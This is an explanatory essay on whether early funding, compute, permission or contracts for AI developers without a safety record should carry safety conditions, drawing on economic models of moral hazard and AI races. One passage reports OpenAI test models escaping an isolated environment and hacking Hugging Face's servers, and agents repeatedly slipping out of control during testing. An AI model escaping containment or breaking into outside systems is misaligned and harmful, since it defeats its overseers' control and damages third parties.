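# Conditional and unconditional early support for AI developers without a safety track record

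## What is early support, and why does no safety record exist yet?

Early support for a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) is money, computing power, legal permission, leniency, a contract or a public endorsement that reaches the developer before anyone can judge its safety practices by their results. Its backers include investors, donors, customers and governments. Support is conditional when the developer can receive or keep it only by doing something the backer specified in advance. It is unconditional when the developer keeps the support whatever it later does about safety. The sums are large. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reported an August count of $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in California in 2026, half of it linked to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

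Before it commits, a backer can refuse support or set terms, but it has almost no evidence about the developer's conduct. That evidence comes later, from incidents, audits and promises kept or broken. By then the backer tends to have less influence, because the developer may have customers, revenue and other backers.

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described this pattern for technology in general and called it the "dilemma of control". Nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma in practice, attributes the loss of control to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. In California, for example, AI investment helped move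 the state budget from a multi-billion-dollar deficit to a surplus, according to projections that the Los Angeles Times cited, so the state now has something to lose if its AI companies slow down. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI in November 2026.

The pattern has exceptions. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's three assumptions, which concern time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time is shaky for AI developers because they keep raising money. OpenAI was in its tenth year and had 500 million weekly users when the Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round in 2025. *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that SoftBank still obtained the right to reduce its investment if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the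 year. This condition came late, though it concerned corporate structure and not safety.

Early backers do not always have much power, because their influence depends on the developer's alternatives as well as the developer's age. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other former Google researchers founded in August 2026, had more willing investors than room in its first funding round, by Dean's account in Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). An investor who insisted on awkward terms would probably have lost its place to another.

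Collingridge looked for ways to keep a technology controllable rather than for better forecasting. A backer following this approach would ask how much of its support it could later take back, which varies a good deal with the kind of support.

### Kinds of support

Equity is money in return for shares. Discovery Loop, for example, recently raised $1.2 billion in its first round, when it had 43 staff, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. With a grant, the backer takes no shares and expects no repayment. SPRIND (2026), the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is spending €125 million on ten European teams that hope to become leading AI laboratories, and a team that lasts to the end can receive €26.5 million.

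Some backers give developers time on the computers that train AI models. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* (2026) announced one such award to a group led by the Italian company Domyn. The group won up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputers, for one year, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. Canada instead has a C$1 billion fund that pays between 50% and 80% of smaller companies' eligible computing costs, as BetaKit reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund*.

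Permission is an approval, or a decision not to object, that lets a developer do something it otherwise could not. In October 2025 OpenAI made a set of commitments, the restructuring agreements, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who then did not oppose its change of corporate form. Such a permission is hard to price, but SoftBank's right to reduce its part of a $40 billion funding round gives some idea of how much money depended on it.

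Leniency means an authority holds back from rules or penalties it could impose. A safe harbour is conditional leniency that gives legal protection to a developer that meets a stated standard. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which leaves six companies to police themselves, is closer to unconditional leniency.

Contracts give a developer revenue and a customer it can name. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Endorsement requires the least from the backer. Discovery Loop has more than 200 individual investors, and Infobae listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in the field, among them. Their names may well help the company more than their money, because other investors and job applicants notice them.

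Every one of these leaves something behind that the backer cannot recover.

| Kind of support | What the backer can still withdraw | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Later rounds and instalments not yet paid | Money already paid in |
| Grant | Later instalments | Money already spent |
| Computing power | The remaining hours | The trained model and the know-how |
| Permission | Sometimes the approval itself | Investment that others made in reliance on it |
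| Leniency | Restraint in future | Whatever it built or released in the meantime |
| Contract | Renewal, and often the unfinished part | Payment for finished work, and the reference |
| Endorsement | The endorser's good word | Money and staff that the endorsement attracted |

A backer can withdraw computing power by closing the account, but it can't undo the release of a model. EUROPA is to release its model as open source, and once people have downloaded it, nobody can recall the copies. Permission may be legally reversible but very difficult to reverse in practice. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit his deal with OpenAI in light of evidence from a trial, as described in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). By then, investors had had half a year to rely on the new structure. Leniency is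 easier to end, because an authority needs no one's consent to start enforcing, but enforcement begins only after the conduct it is meant to prevent.

### Why the record is missing

A safety track record is evidence from past conduct and incidents that outsiders can use to predict how carefully a developer will act. A developer may lack one because the company or its latest model is new.

New companies are the simpler case. In January 2026, *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue and eager investors* (Clark, 2026) reported on a wave of "neolabs", start-ups that put long-term research ahead of immediate profit. Discovery Loop, which fits this description, had named no product or launch date by December, though it had run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, work to improve its models and infrastructure. Public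 money can arrive even earlier. European countries have agreed on more than €1 billion of initial funding for a joint public-private laboratory that should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The laboratory is not yet operating, so it has no conduct to examine.

Backers in this position usually judge the founders instead. *Our investment in Discovery Loop*, by Radical Ventures, one of the two lead investors, praises an "exceptional" founding team and recounts what its members built at Google. This history is good evidence of competence but weaker evidence about safety, because Google supplied the rules and reviewers the founders worked under, and at Discovery Loop they write the rules themselves. Public programmes also rely on evidence that a team can build. Applicants for the EuroHPC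 award had to show that they had already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and SPRIND's jury asks for evidence of shipped systems.

An established company has past conduct to judge and often a safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. But its past conduct involved weaker models. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A backer would have learned little about how OpenAI would contain these models from a clean record with models that lacked the skill to break out.

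In his complaint, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping the test environment, according to CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. If some of those episodes came before July, OpenAI already had part of the record that outsiders lacked. A backer can ask for access to a record that a company holds, but can do much less when no record exists yet.

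Waiting does not reliably solve the second problem. Bonta's complaint cites a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Some knowledge about a developer carries over from one model to the next, such as whether it reports incidents promptly and has kept earlier promises, but knowledge about whether its safeguards work carries over much less well. The safety record is therefore missing again after each large gain in capability. "Early" describes the state of the evidence more than the age of the company, so even a tenth funding round can be early support.

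### From unconditional to fully conditional

Support can be more or less conditional. In the least conditional form, the backer provides money and keeps no say over safety. In a slightly more conditional form, the backer states expectations but has no remedy if the developer fails to meet them. Discovery Loop's legal form is an example of the second. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so investors know what to expect, but this legal form gives them no means of recovering their money. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI set expectations and also gave the donor a voice, through a seat on the board.

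Staged support goes further: the backer releases it in parts, or tranches, and holds a review or checks a milestone before each one. In SPRIND's programme, for example, ten teams receive up to €3 million each for the first stage. A jury then picks up to six for another €8 million each, and later up to three for a further €15.5 million each. If SPRIND fills every place, the stages cost €30 million, €48 million and €46.5 million, which add up to almost exactly the €125 million budget. A team that fails the first review has had at most €3 million, or about 11% of what a finalist gets, so the agency keeps most of its influence after the first payment.

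Support can be strictly conditional and still place no condition on safety. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a presentation for applicants, lists the milestones for each stage and four criteria for the jury: approach, implementation, team and economic viability. The milestones include technical proof points, control of computing costs and readiness for large investors. None of them mentions safety, though the binding terms are in the official call and the contracts. According to the public description in SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*, the jury likewise judges which teams show the greatest "breakthrough innovation potential". The agency could add a safety milestone to the same reviews.

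At the far end of the scale, the backer pays only after someone has verified the result. For safety, this would normally be an external assessor, a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety controls. Paying on results protects the backer best, but it favours companies that already have other funds, because a developer that needs the money to begin cannot wait for it.

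Conditions also differ in when the developer has to meet them. Canada's fund requires companies to meet its conditions before they receive anything. A company must have fewer than 500 employees, a commercialisation plan and an existing agreement to buy computing, and it must either earn revenue or have raised a first major round of venture capital. The EuroHPC award set conditions for both before and after the decision. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*, applicants needed experience with large models, and the winner had to commit to complying with the EU's AI Act and covering all 24 official languages. A backer that checks only beforehand learns what the applicant was like when it decided, so it needs later conditions if it wants to influence what the developer does with the support.

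The two sorts of condition address different problems. When a backer cannot tell careful applicants from less careful ones, its offer tends to attract the less careful, which economists call adverse selection. A landlord who never asks for references, for example, will get a disproportionate number of applications from tenants whom other landlords have turned away. Conditions that applicants must meet before receiving support help prevent this, provided they test for care and not only for skill.

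Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss and cannot fully observe one's conduct. A driver who hires a car with full damage cover may take it down a rough track that he would avoid in his own car, and the hire company sees the car only when it comes back. Selecting careful applicants does not help, because they can become less careful once they are covered. The backer has to observe the developer's conduct after support begins, or leave the developer with part of the loss.

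A soft budget constraint is the expectation that a backer will rescue or fund a developer again after a failure, because the backer would lose more by stopping. A family that has paid a builder for half a kitchen will usually pay the overrun too, because half a kitchen is useless to them, and the builder knows this. Staged support is vulnerable to the same problem, because a threat to stop after the second stage is believable only if the backer is ready to write off the first two. SPRIND is partly protected because its plan requires it to drop at least four of the ten teams at the first review, and the programme would survive the loss of any one team. The EuroHPC award has a single winner, and AI Central notes that there is no fallback if that winner fails.

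A clawback is a backer's right to take back support it has already given if the recipient breaks a condition. For example, an employer that pays for a training course may recover the fee from anyone who leaves within two years. California's current claim against OpenAI is different. The state is asking a court to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and must first prove a breach of general law. With a clawback, the backer and the developer have agreed beforehand on what counts as a breach and what the developer must then give back. But a clawback works only while there is something to recover. A start-up that has spent its grant on salaries and computing may be unable to repay it, and a published model cannot be taken back.

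## Does early support lead developers to take more risk?

A clawback works by giving the developer something to lose. Much of the argument over whether early support makes developers reckless is also about what they stand to lose. A developer that keeps its support whatever happens may still lose a great deal by failing, which gives it good reason to be careful. That reason is weaker if it expects someone else to cover the loss. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

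### Care or speed: a worked example

Suppose a developer gains 10 if its project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Taking care costs 2 and cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%. A failure would cost outsiders 100, and the developer pays none of that. The developer's expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 2 = 7.9 with care and 0.90 × 10 = 9 without it, so it skips care. Care would have reduced the outsiders' expected loss from 10 to 1, saving them 9 at a cost of 2.

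Before any backer appears, the developer is already careless because most of the loss falls on other people. The question is therefore whether early support makes the developer more or less careful.

A flat grant doesn't change whether the developer takes care. If a donor gives 5 and lets the developer keep it whatever happens, the developer's payoff becomes 12.9 with care and 14 without. Skipping care still pays 1.1 more, the same as before the grant, and a grant of 500 wouldn't change that difference.

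A large enough stake in success does lead the developer to take care. Care lowers the chance of failure by 9 percentage points, so it is worth 9% of what the developer gains from success. That exceeds the cost of 2 once success is worth more than about 22.2. At a stake of 30, the developer expects 27.7 with care and 27 without, so it takes care out of self-interest alone.

If the same developer expects a rescue worth 24 when it fails, it can expect 27.94 with care and 29.4 without, so it goes back to skipping care. The developer's choice depends on the gap between succeeding and failing, which the rescue has narrowed from 30 to 6. A much smaller rescue would have been enough, since at a stake of 30, anything above about 7.8 brings the gap below 22.2.

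A bonus for verified care works even at the original stake of 10, because it raises the payoff from taking care without also raising the payoff from taking risk. Any bonus larger than the margin of 1.1 is enough. This assumes that somebody can verify care without error, and a backer relying on imperfect audits would have to pay more.

| Case | Expected gain with care | Expected gain without care | Developer's choice |
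|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 10, no support | 7.9 | 9 | Skips care |
| Flat grant of 5 | 12.9 | 14 | Skips care |
| Stake of 30 | 27.7 | 27 | Takes care |
| Stake of 30, expected rescue of 24 | 27.94 | 29.4 | Skips care |
| Stake of 10, bonus of 1.5 for verified care | 9.4 | 9 | Takes care |

Only the rescue makes the developer less careful than it would have been without support. Moral hazard therefore depends on who bears the loss, and giving money without conditions does not create it. If the developer keeps a grant of 13 after a failure, it remains careless, because it expects 20.9 with care and 22 without. If it must return the grant after a failure, it expects 20.77 with care and 20.70 without, so it takes care. A court that made it pay 13 of the outsiders' loss of 100 would have the same effect. Both remedies work only if the developer still has 13 to hand over.

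However, the example does not justify the flat grant, because the donor has paid for a project that does outsiders an expected 10 of harm and could have prevented most of that harm for slightly more than 1.1.

### Who takes the offer

Support also affects which developers come forward. Suppose one developer is always careful and another never is. A promise of 24 after a failure is worth 0.24 to the careful developer and 2.4 to the careless one. If the backer asks for shares worth 1 in return, the careful developer turns the offer down and the careless one accepts. The backer then expects to pay out 2.4 for every 1 it receives. This adverse selection happens even though neither developer has changed its conduct.

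A bonus for verified care attracts the careful developer more strongly, because that developer already does the work required, while the other must first spend 2. A flat grant is worth the same to both, so it does not sort them.

But strict terms can drive away good applicants that, like Discovery Loop, have other investors waiting. The backer is then left with developers that had no better offer. Those developers may be careful, but a backer would want to know why other investors had passed them over.

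### Who expects a second cheque

The rescue in the example was promised, but a soft budget constraint can exist without a promise. The term comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who wrote in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) about state enterprises in socialist economies. These enterprises could lose money year after year because the state kept covering their losses with subsidies, tax relief or new credit. Their managers knew this, so they were less careful about costs.

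*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why a sensible lender might end up in the same position. The lender cannot tell good projects from bad ones when it makes the first loan. Suppose it lends 10, and a bad project returns nothing unless the lender puts in another 10, after which it returns 14. The lender would not knowingly spend 20 to get 14, but once the first 10 is gone, it does better to spend 10 more and recover 14 than to lose everything. Owners of bad projects foresee this and apply. Dewatripont and Maskin found that scattered lenders can have an advantage here, because a lender that would capture less of the benefit from refinancing can more believably threaten to stop.

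In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a government "backstop" while discussing how to pay for the company's data centres, as reported in Transformer's *A federal AI backstop is not as insane as it sounds*. She said a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and let the company borrow more against its assets. Lenders charge less for a guaranteed loan because someone else, in this case the taxpayer, will repay them if the borrower cannot.

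The reaction was hostile. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Friar quickly retracted the remark, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

These denials probably did not settle what lenders and developers expect. Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, quoted in Transformer, asked what the case against a bailout would be if winning an AI race against China is as vital as politicians claim. In Dewatripont and Maskin's terms, a government that calls a company essential has announced that it would lose more by ending its support than by continuing it. California is in a milder version of this position because its budget now relies on AI investment.

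The guarantee that Friar described would have covered unpaid debts. Nobody in the episode proposed to pay for the consequences of an accident, such as harm to the public. The guarantee would make a developer less careful about safety only if a safety failure could also bankrupt it, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. This is plausible for a company that borrows heavily to build data centres.

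Transformer itself argued for public finance because advanced AI may be too expensive and uncertain for private capital, its benefits would be widely spread, and a government that paid for it would be able to oversee the risks more closely. It recommended that the government back the whole sector instead of one winner and take something in return, perhaps shares. Spreading the money would make it easier to let any one company fail. Shares would give the government part of the gain, but they would also increase its losses if it refused to rescue a company.

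### What rivals change

The developer in the worked example has no competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled several teams that each want to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the chance of a disaster depends on the winner's safety level. A team that expects a close finish gives up some safety to get ahead. Its rivals do the same, so all the teams become less safe and may gain little ground on one another. More teams, or stronger enmity between them, can increase the danger.

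A backer could worsen such a race without offering any rescue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this in a model where three laboratories each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The laboratories face a dangerous period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps a business of some value and one also wins a commercial prize. Laboratories that arrive earlier have better odds of winning it.

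Some of the headline figures are inputs to Gan's model. Gan assumed that racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then used the model to calculate the effect of a rule that set the same research share for every laboratory, chosen to maximise their joint value. Under that rule, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If the starting risk were 25% instead, the rule would reduce it to about 4%.

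| Setting in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 81% |
| Three, with a smaller prize for the winner | 8% | 49% |
| Three, with a larger prize for the winner | 95% | 81% |
| One of three slows to the common rule's pace | 35% at the other two | 57% |
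| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

For two reasons, racing laboratories go faster than the common rule would allow. First, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest. This resembles moral hazard, but it arises without a backer. Second, each laboratory improves its odds of winning by arriving early. In the baseline, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. Most of that difference comes from the contest for the prize. But Gan fitted the strength of the contest to the assumed pace, so this is an estimate of what it would take to explain such fast racing, not a measurement of real companies. When the starting risk is 25%, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation.

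In the worked example, a larger gain from success made care worthwhile. In a race, the effect of a larger gain depends on whether a developer keeps it as long as nothing terrible happens or gets it only by beating the others. When the prize for winning makes up half of the industry's final value, the risk is 75%. The risk falls to 49% if the prize makes up a quarter and rises to 81% if it makes up three quarters. A customer who signs a long contract that does not depend on who comes first adds to the safer kind of gain. Investors who value a company on its chance of dominating the market add to the riskier kind, and may do so even if their contracts contain safety conditions.

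Backers can also bring in more competitors. The risk rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes that the total danger when all laboratories move at the same pace does not depend on how many there are, so the risk rises only because each one has more rivals to beat and takes into account a smaller share of the danger. Funding a careful newcomer could therefore make the whole industry less safe. This is awkward for public programmes that want to create new leading laboratories, though their sponsors could reasonably reply that the model leaves out what a country gains by having one.

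A condition on a single developer reduces risk much less than a rule for the whole industry would. In the paper's model, when one of the three laboratories slows to the common rule's pace, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule for all three would bring. The paper also models the voluntary White House accord, which covers several companies but does not limit their speed.

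### Can rivals restrain one another?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without anyone imposing a common rule. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop its capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

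Two other numbers describe the market. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is the larger. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant level of risk that would make a race worth exactly as much to the firms as it is in the model. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent restraint cannot last.
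- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint can last and unconditional racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would earn more if both held back. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until a determined rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The leading firm therefore races, and both firms can end up stuck in a race that neither wants.

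Funding safety research that every developer can use may encourage restraint without placing a condition on any of them. If safety knowledge advances at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress also makes racing somewhat less dangerous, which weakens the incentive for restraint, but under the paper's assumptions the lower cutoffs matter at least as much.

An expected rescue would have the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms in this model don't care about the public. They hold back only because a disaster would cost them future profits. If they expected a government to restore those profits, they would act as though the hazard were lower. That could take them below a cutoff, so the lesson from the worked example seems to apply to rivals too.

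The race models differ on whether information about rivals makes a race safer. Armstrong and his co-authors found that danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its new AI models can build up a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they mainly use information to judge how much safety they can or must give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can answer a burst of speed with one of their own, which makes speeding up less tempting. Developers release new models several times a year and react to each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. It gives backers a reason to require that a developer admit external assessors before release.

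### When does a safety subsidy buy safety?

A backer might try to avoid these problems by paying for safety directly. Whether this works depends on how the developer uses the effort it saves or responds to the lower risk.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are alike, more expensive computing power increases safety only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. Under the same condition, cheaper computing power reduces safety. This is directly relevant to Europe's awards of supercomputer time and Canada's payments towards computing costs, because developers can use the computing power for either safety or performance.

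The same paper found that a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make a disaster as unlikely as the backer wants. Supporting a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals also usually reduces the risk, but supporting one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. A backer would therefore need to know how much more careful the developer it supports is, but early on there is no safety track record to judge this by.

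Han, Pereira and colleagues compared rewards with penalties in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021). Penalties could slow unsafe developers, but in some conditions they also held back useful innovation. Rewards for developers that followed safety measures could, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping it safe. The extra speed is harmless as long as it goes to developers that are in fact safe. In an earlier paper, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), the same group found that developers' interests clash with society's only for some combinations of risk and timing, so a penalty may help in some races but be pointless in others.

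In Gan's model, laboratories offset part of a safety gain by moving faster. Suppose every laboratory has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the difference from customers, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would leave a risk of about 4%. Laboratories also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it produces a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but with the faster pace it falls only to 66%. Across the cases with better safety research, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. On these figures, most of the safety gain from the subsidy remains.

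*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market without such a race, and subsidies look better there. One company provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost those firms money. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training, and safer models bring the firms more profit and the provider higher fees.

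Tsoy compares three ways to increase safety training. Audits that enforce a minimum standard increase it if the standard is higher than what the companies would have done anyway, but they reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents also increase safety and reduce profits. Subsidies increase both, but someone has to fund them, and they have to go to the right company. A subsidy to the firms raises the total if they are already paying for safety training, but if the provider does so much that the firms have stopped, the subsidy must go to the provider.

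These subsidies lower the price of safety training, so a company receives more only by doing more of it. That makes them conditional support in substance, much like the bonus for verified care. The favourable result also rests on the strong assumptions that enforcement is perfect, there is no catastrophic risk, and nobody wins a prize for being first. Tsoy's model probably describes everyday chatbot errors fairly well. For the most capable models, where a lead of a few months may be worth billions, Gan's assumptions about rivalry seem more realistic, and developers are likely to use part of any safety subsidy to move faster.

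### What happened when people played the race

All these results come from mathematics or simulation. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, most of whom played the full game in pairs.

Each player played a company. In every round, the company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned it more that round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. Only the winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending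 on the group.

Players chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% of rounds at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found almost no difference. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. It differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect that was barely statistically significant. Players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict how they raced.

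The findings about rivalry are exploratory, since the researchers looked for these patterns after the planned tests had failed. In one regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, the link was much weaker and narrowly missed significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives a small effect in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, who were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were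 ahead. The experiment provides better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them take more risk.

The experiment also provides little evidence about moral hazard, because the players bore the danger themselves, with no backer and no offer of rescue. Every group had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They accept that the game does not fully represent a real AI company, but value it because a researcher can change one thing, such as the size of the risk, and keep everything else the same. Nobody can do that with OpenAI and its competitors. Their results also give reason to be careful about inferring motives from behaviour. Language models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond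 differently to their opponents, and some could recite the rules while failing to keep track of the race. Two companies that cut the same corner may likewise have done so for different reasons, and would then respond differently to the same condition.

A researcher can use a stylised game to show that an effect is possible and to find the assumption that produces it, but not to establish how large the effect would be in a real company. A company has a board, regulators, employees who may resign and a reputation that lasts longer than the game's nine rounds. It also has more than £2 at stake, which could make its managers more careful or much less careful.

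### The case that secure funding makes developers safer

Early support can also reduce risk-taking. A developer that lives from one funding round to the next may cut corners because it lacks the money to work carefully. Having enough money to finish the work properly eases that pressure, and this could happen even if the support is unconditional.

One change to the worked example shows this effect. At a stake of 30, the developer chose to take care because its expected gain was 27.7 with care and 27 without. Suppose that care also delays the product, and that the delay brings a 5% chance of running out of money first. The expected gain with care drops to 0.95 × 29.7 − 2, or about 26.2, so the developer now rushes. Even a 2.4% chance would have been enough to make it rush. An unconditional grant that covers the delay removes this danger and makes care the better choice again. The same grant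 would not lead a developer with a stake of 10 to take care, because that developer lacked a motive, not time.

A company close to bankruptcy may also have little left to lose. If it would go bankrupt whether it failed or succeeded slowly, only a quick success is worth anything, so a gamble looks attractive.

A few results from the 2026 models suggest the same. Tsoy found that stronger competition among the firms using an AI model can reduce total spending on safety, partly because it lowers the profits that pay for it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patient firms are at least as likely as impatient ones to hold back, and more likely when the danger grows with the gap between capabilities and safety knowledge. A developer with several years of secure funding can probably be more patient, but this is an inference, since they did not model funding. Researchers have studied a related idea, tolerance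 for early failure, in science and venture capital.

The models in which racing looks worst could not have shown this benefit, because their developers face no financial pressure for a grant to relieve. Gan's laboratories never run short of money, and development costs Fudenberg and Koh's firms nothing. This omission is a gap in the theory more than evidence against secure funding. I have found no model in these papers that includes both a shortage of money and a race for a prize.

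The effect of secure funding on risk-taking depends on why the developer skimps on safety. Funding reduces risk if the developer already has its own reasons to be careful and lacks only time or money. It does little if outsiders bear nearly all the harm, since the developer then has little reason to spend the money on safety. It can increase risk if the developer uses the money to move faster against a close rival, or takes it as a sign that more funding will follow after a failure.

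These circumstances differ between developers. A small laboratory with a year's cash and no close competitor is a reasonable candidate for money without conditions. The largest companies are probably constrained more by rivalry than by lack of money. They have raised tens of billions of dollars, and Gan reports that people inside the industry object to slowing down because they fear losing commercial leadership to a rival. Friar's remark suggests that even OpenAI did not find capital plentiful, but she was describing a shortage of money to build data centres faster. A guarantee would have let the company build more, and her proposal did not tie the savings to safety.

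## What did the first backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic ask for, and did it hold?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took their first large sums before anyone could judge how carefully they would work. Several of their backers feared dangerous AI and tried to attach terms to their support. Most of the deals date from 2014 to 2023, when the companies were smaller and their models much weaker, but one set of terms was still in court in October 2026.

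### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, the condition came from the developer. Press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million. The technology news site The Information reported at the time that DeepMind's founders had pressed Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson, writing in The Economist's magazine *1843*, described a fuller agreement that would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built. AGI is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

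Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether it met or decided anything. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in 2021 that the talks had ended, according to the Wall Street Journal. Instead, a council of mostly Google executives was to review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit now builds the Gemini models.

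Another promise from the sale also did not hold. TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had got Google to commit to not using their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In February 2025, Google deleted a pledge against building AI for weapons from its published principles.

Before the sale, the founders had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign. Afterwards, Google owned the shares and paid for the staff and computers. The founders could still resign or sue over an agreement the public had never seen, but either would have hurt them badly.

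### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

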